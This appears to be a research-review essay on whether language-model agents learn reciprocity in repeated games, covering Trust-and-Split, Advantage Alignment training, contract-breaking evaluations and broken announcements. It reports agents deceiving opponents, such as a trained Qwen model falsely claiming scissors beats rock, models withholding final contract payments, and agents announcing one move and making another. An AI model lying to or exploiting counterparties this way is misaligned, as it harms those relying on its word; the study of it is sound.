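In the main game, Trust-and-Split, two players divide ten coins in each of ten rounds. Each player privately receives rock, paper or scissors, and the two hands always differ. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10 points, and the other values it at 1. Each sends the other a message, and then both request a number of coins at the same time. If the requests total more than ten, the players share the coins in proportion to their requests. Both players see the hands and requests before the next round.

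Players do best together if they report their hands honestly and give every coin to the winning hand. Each then averages 50 points a round. If both always ask for all ten coins, each averages 27.5.

A player who holds the losing hand but asks for everything gains 5 points, and the other player loses 50. The offender then loses an average of 25 points in one round of retaliation, because it loses 50 if it holds the winning hand and nothing otherwise. Tit for tat therefore deters a one-off defection once δ reaches 0.2, compared with 2/3 in the prisoner's dilemma, so reciprocity should be easy to sustain in this game.

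Piche and colleagues used ordinary reinforcement learning to train models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families against copies of themselves, with each player maximising its own reward. All of them learned to play greedily in Trust-and-Split, in a similar game without messages, and in a prisoner's dilemma with the standard payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma, their payoffs started above the level for mutual defection and gradually fell to it. In Trust-and-Split, they still reported their hands honestly but then asked for all the coins. This training method treats the other player as a fixed part of the environment. While neither player retaliates reliably, defection earns more, so both probably learn to defect before reciprocity can develop.

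The researchers also trained unconditional cooperators by rewarding both players for their combined score. When two of these cooperators played each other, each earned 49.9 points per round. Against greedy agents, the cooperators earned only 17.5, while the greedy agents earned 50.6. Compared with what each player earned when two cooperators met, the greedy agents gained less than one point and the cooperators lost about 32.

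### Exploiting a frozen model

Piche and colleagues then trained Qwen 2.5 7B against a frozen GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model set to low reasoning effort. The smaller model did badly at first, but after about 50 training steps it began to exploit its opponent, and the gap between their rewards kept growing.

It did this partly by misstating the rules. When it held scissors against rock, for example, it would claim that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get more of the coins. GPT-OSS-120B accepted such claims and spent its reasoning on arithmetic instead of considering whether its opponent was lying. A run against GPT-5 nano, also at low reasoning effort, looked similar after about 150 steps, but the researchers ran it only once. This kind of exploitation takes little compute, since each of these runs took about 56 hours on a single graphics processor.

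A fixed reciprocal rule could probably have prevented most of the damage. A program can look up which hand wins, so a false claim about the rules has no effect on it. It could still act on a false report of the other player's hand, but it would detect the lie before the next round.

But tit for tat would need a careful definition of defection, because a greedy player with the winning hand asks for all ten coins, just as a cooperative player would. Tit for tat would therefore go back to cooperating after about half of all rounds. If the greedy player reports its hands honestly, it would average about 41 points a round and tit for tat would average 26. A better rule would keep retaliating until the other player gives up the coins while holding the losing hand. That would reduce the greedy player's average to 32.5 and raise the retaliating player's average to 27.

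Telling a model to follow a reciprocal rule was less effective. Piche and colleagues prompted an untrained model to play tit for tat. This worked in the prisoner's dilemma but did not produce robust cooperation in the two coin- and item-splitting games. Their prompt had the model judge the other player by the previous round alone, which may partly explain the weaker result.

### How Advantage Alignment works

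The researchers next trained agents to reciprocate, using a method that Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues had developed for smaller neural networks in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (2024). This is a form of opponent shaping, in which a learner accounts for how its actions affect what the other player learns. Agents trained with an earlier opponent-shaping method had learned tit for tat, but the computation that method required grew with the square of the number of parameters, which made it impractical for language models.

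The method relies on each action's advantage, which is how much better the action turned out than the player's average. Ordinary reinforcement learning makes an action more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Advantage Alignment adds a second term. Let a(t) be the agent's own advantage in round t, and b(t) the other player's. Training then proceeds as follows:

1. Play a complete game and estimate both players' advantages in every round.
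2. Add up the agent's earlier advantages, giving recent rounds more weight: H(t) = γa(t − 1) + γ²a(t − 2) + …, where γ is slightly below 1.
3. Multiply this sum by the other player's current advantage and by βγ, where β sets the strength of the new term.
4. Make the agent's action more likely if a(t) + βγb(t)H(t) is positive, and less likely if it is negative.

The sign of the added term depends on how the agent has been doing and how its current action affects the other player.

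| Agent's recent results | Action helps the other player | Action harms the other player |
|---|---|---|
| Better than average | Encouraged | Discouraged |
| Worse than average | Discouraged | Encouraged |

Suppose β is 0.5, γ is 0.9, and cooperating has an advantage of −0.5 for the agent and +2 for the other player. If the agent's advantage in the only earlier round was +2, the added term is 1.62 and the total is 1.12, so the agent becomes more likely to cooperate. If the earlier advantage was −2, the total is −2.12, so the agent becomes less likely to cooperate. Ordinary reinforcement learning would discourage cooperation in both cases.

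So the agent learns to help after good treatment and retaliate after bad treatment, much like tit for tat. This gives an opponent that learns from its own rewards a reason to treat the agent well. Duque and colleagues derive the term by assuming that the other player chooses an action more often when it expects that action to earn more.

The agent needs access to the other player's rewards during training, but not afterward. When β, the strength of the added term, was zero, agents in the prisoner's dilemma ended at 1 point a round, compared with 2.96 under the full method. If β was too large, agents could increase the added term by doing badly themselves.

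*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives a version for more than two players, which adds up the effects on all the other players. The added term uses a single number for the agent's past results, regardless of who caused them, so it does not single out the player who defected. Retaliation has the same problem in large groups.

### Training against the reciprocal agent

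To test the result, Piche and colleagues froze agents trained with Advantage Alignment and trained new agents against them with ordinary reinforcement learning. The new agents could not exploit the frozen agents and learned to cooperate instead. The table shows average points per round in Trust-and-Split.

| Agent | Opponent | Agent's payoff | Opponent's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional cooperator | Its own copy | 49.9 | 49.9 |
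| Unconditional cooperator | Greedy agent | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Its own copy | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Greedy agent | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment | Unconditional cooperator | 44.9 | 37.1 |

Against greedy agents, Advantage Alignment scored only 1.3 points less than it would have by being greedy. The stricter coded rule described above would do about as well. But in two of the eight training runs, the agents became greedy, which lowers the averages in the table. If those two earned 27.5 when playing against copies of themselves, the other six averaged about 46. The two greedy agents may also account for most of the apparent exploitation of unconditional cooperators.

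A developer could discard such agents before deployment, but the failures show that training does not guarantee that an agent will learn to reciprocate. The method also failed in all three runs with another model, Olmo 3 7B, whose output became malformed after about 400 steps. The researchers had not adjusted the settings for that model.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the trained agents cooperated with cooperators and lost only the first round to constant defectors, as a coded tit for tat would. The game had no random errors, so it tested resistance to exploitation but not recovery from mistakes. In one example game, an agent retaliated once and resumed cooperating when its opponent did. Two such agents could still take turns defecting after an accidental defection, as two tit-for-tat players do. Training with randomly flipped moves might make the agents more forgiving, but the researchers did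 not try it.

### Cooperators that keep learning

Freezing an agent also protects it from an opponent that tries to influence its training. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained pairs of Gemma 2 2B models on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. When both models were ordinary learners, they ended up defecting against each other and earned 1 point each per round.

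The researchers then replaced one learner with a "shaper". The ordinary learner updated its strategy every 20 rounds, while the shaper updated every 100 so that it could learn how its behaviour changed the other player over time. The shaper first cooperated often, then cut back to a level that kept its opponent cooperating, and finally cooperated even less. After training, it earned 3.96 points a round and its opponent earned 0.10. The result was similar whether the opponent initially cooperated about 25%, 50% or 75% of the time.

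A frozen tit-for-tat agent would have prevented this, because it would have stopped cooperating as soon as the shaper did. But shaping can also help the other player. When the researchers changed the shaper's rewards so that mutual cooperation gave it the most, the pair learned to cooperate and the ordinary learner earned 2.86. An agent that keeps learning can therefore end up much better or much worse off, depending on its opponent's rewards.

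### Opponents that can read the code

An opponent that can read the agent's program does not need to train against it. In the games that Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner studied, each program received the other's source code and could base its moves on it. This also makes new forms of cooperation possible. For example, a program could cooperate only with an exact copy of itself, which would make cooperation worthwhile for two such programs even in a single round. Tit for tat cannot achieve this because it needs later rounds in which to retaliate.

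Language models can read such a program's code and predict its behavior fairly well. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner gave models the code of 239 strategies and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a player that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time after the researchers removed comments and class names, and 84% of the time after they replaced every name with a random string. Making the code hard to read would therefore give a developer little protection. Models were less accurate on strategies with random moves.

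In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the programs inspected their opponents' code most in the first match and much less afterwards. As they moved towards tit for tat, they relied mainly on the history of moves. A fixed reciprocal rule would probably have been enough here.

The result was less favourable in the study's other game, the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid collecting coins of two colours. A player earns 1 point for a coin of its own colour and loses 2 when the other player takes one. Under replicator dynamics, agents told simply to maximise their payoff displaced both cooperative and deceptive agents, whatever the starting mix.

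Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that cooperation is harder to program in a game that also requires movement and planning. They did not test a fixed rule under which an agent leaves the other player's coins alone until that player takes one of the agent's, so the result does not show whether reciprocity itself fails in this game or whether the models wrote it badly.

### Breaking a contract near the end

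Commercial agents will often agree on terms before they act. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) simulated supply contracts that lasted 11 weeks. The customer paid in odd weeks and the supplier delivered in even weeks. Prices varied in some simulations, and supplies could spoil or fail to arrive. Neither side could renegotiate, and no outside authority enforced the contract.

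The researchers told the models to maximise their own payoff and paired them with a fixed conditional complier. This program kept to the contract until it observed a breach and then stopped cooperating for good, like grim trigger. The table shows how often each model broke the contract first.

| Model | As customer | As supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 27% | 42% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 44% | 16% |
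| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90% | 29% |

When a partner defected first, the same models retaliated in 89.5% to 100% of games. They were therefore hard to exploit but unreliable partners.

GPT-5.6 Sol typically withheld the final payment after all the goods had arrived. As a customer, it earned 366, while a customer that complied earned 344. The fixed rule could not deter this because no later week remained in which to punish it.

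The next table shows how well conditional compliance works against cruder defectors. It compares the opponent's payoff against this strategy with its payoff against a program that always complies.

| Opponent's behaviour | Against an unconditional complier | Against a conditional complier |
|---|---|---|
| Customer complies | 344 | 344 |
| Customer never pays | 265 | 200 |
| Supplier complies | 50 | 49 |
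| Supplier never delivers | 145 | 56 |

Conditional compliance removed most of what a supplier gained by never delivering. But a supplier that kept the first payment and delivered nothing still earned at least as much as one that complied, though the difference of 7 could be due to chance. A fixed reciprocal rule was therefore not enough at the start or end of the contract. Smaller first and last payments would help, as would having a third party hold the money until delivery.

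Some breaches were unintentional. Sajja and colleagues had a model classify the first breaches from the agents' written reasoning. On average across the three models, 94% of the customers' breaches were deliberate, compared with 56% of the suppliers'. About two-thirds of Gemini's breaches as a supplier were planning failures, such as running out of ingredients or cash. A rule that ends the relationship after one missed delivery would punish these failures as if they were deliberate. Reducing the payment or postponing the delivery date would be more forgiving.

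The models' breach rates fell to between 3% and 13% when prompts included an instruction not to defect first or incentives such as repeated dealings. These prompts also reduced the models' payoffs, in some cases below the conditional complier's. A developer whose agent must earn as much as possible may therefore be reluctant to add such an instruction.

### Promises and lies

Withholding the last payment is a clear case of defection after a partner has come to rely on an agent. *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied broken promises more directly, but found little evidence that agents built trust in order to betray it later. Groups of five agents played six games for ten rounds. In each round, the agents wrote a private plan, announced a move to the group and then chose their actual move. The models were GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6.

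How often a model broke its announcements depended heavily on the game. Claude's rate ranged from 0% to 62%. In the games with the most broken announcements, more than 90% of the breaks already appeared in the model's private plan, although such plans may not fully reflect how a model decides.

In most games, agents broke their announcements at a fairly steady rate or became more honest over time. GPT-5.2 was the exception in the volunteer's dilemma, where everyone loses unless one player makes a sacrifice. The share of announcements it broke rose from 10% in the first round to about a third by the fourth. Only 4.5% of these breaks matched a private plan to deceive, so they look more like changes of mind than a plan to win trust and then exploit it.

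The largest losses began in the first round. In the diner's dilemma, five players split a restaurant bill equally, so each is tempted to order the expensive meal. Each earns 3 if all order the cheap meal and 2 if all order the expensive one. A single Llama agent among four Claude agents averaged 0.02, while the Claude agents averaged 2.62. Llama tended to order the cheap meal when the Claude agents announced that they would, but they then ordered the expensive one.

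A fixed rule that ignored announcements would have limited this loss. One such rule would order the cheap meal first and then copy what most of the group ordered in the previous round. Against four players who always chose the expensive meal, it would lose 1.8 in the first round and earn 2 in each later round, averaging about 1.6.

A rule that responded only to orders would also avoid punishing harmless lies. In all-Llama groups, the agents broke 98% of their announcements, usually by announcing the expensive meal and then ordering the cheap one. They still averaged 2.99 points, almost the full cooperative payoff. Retaliating against every broken announcement would have disrupted this cooperation.
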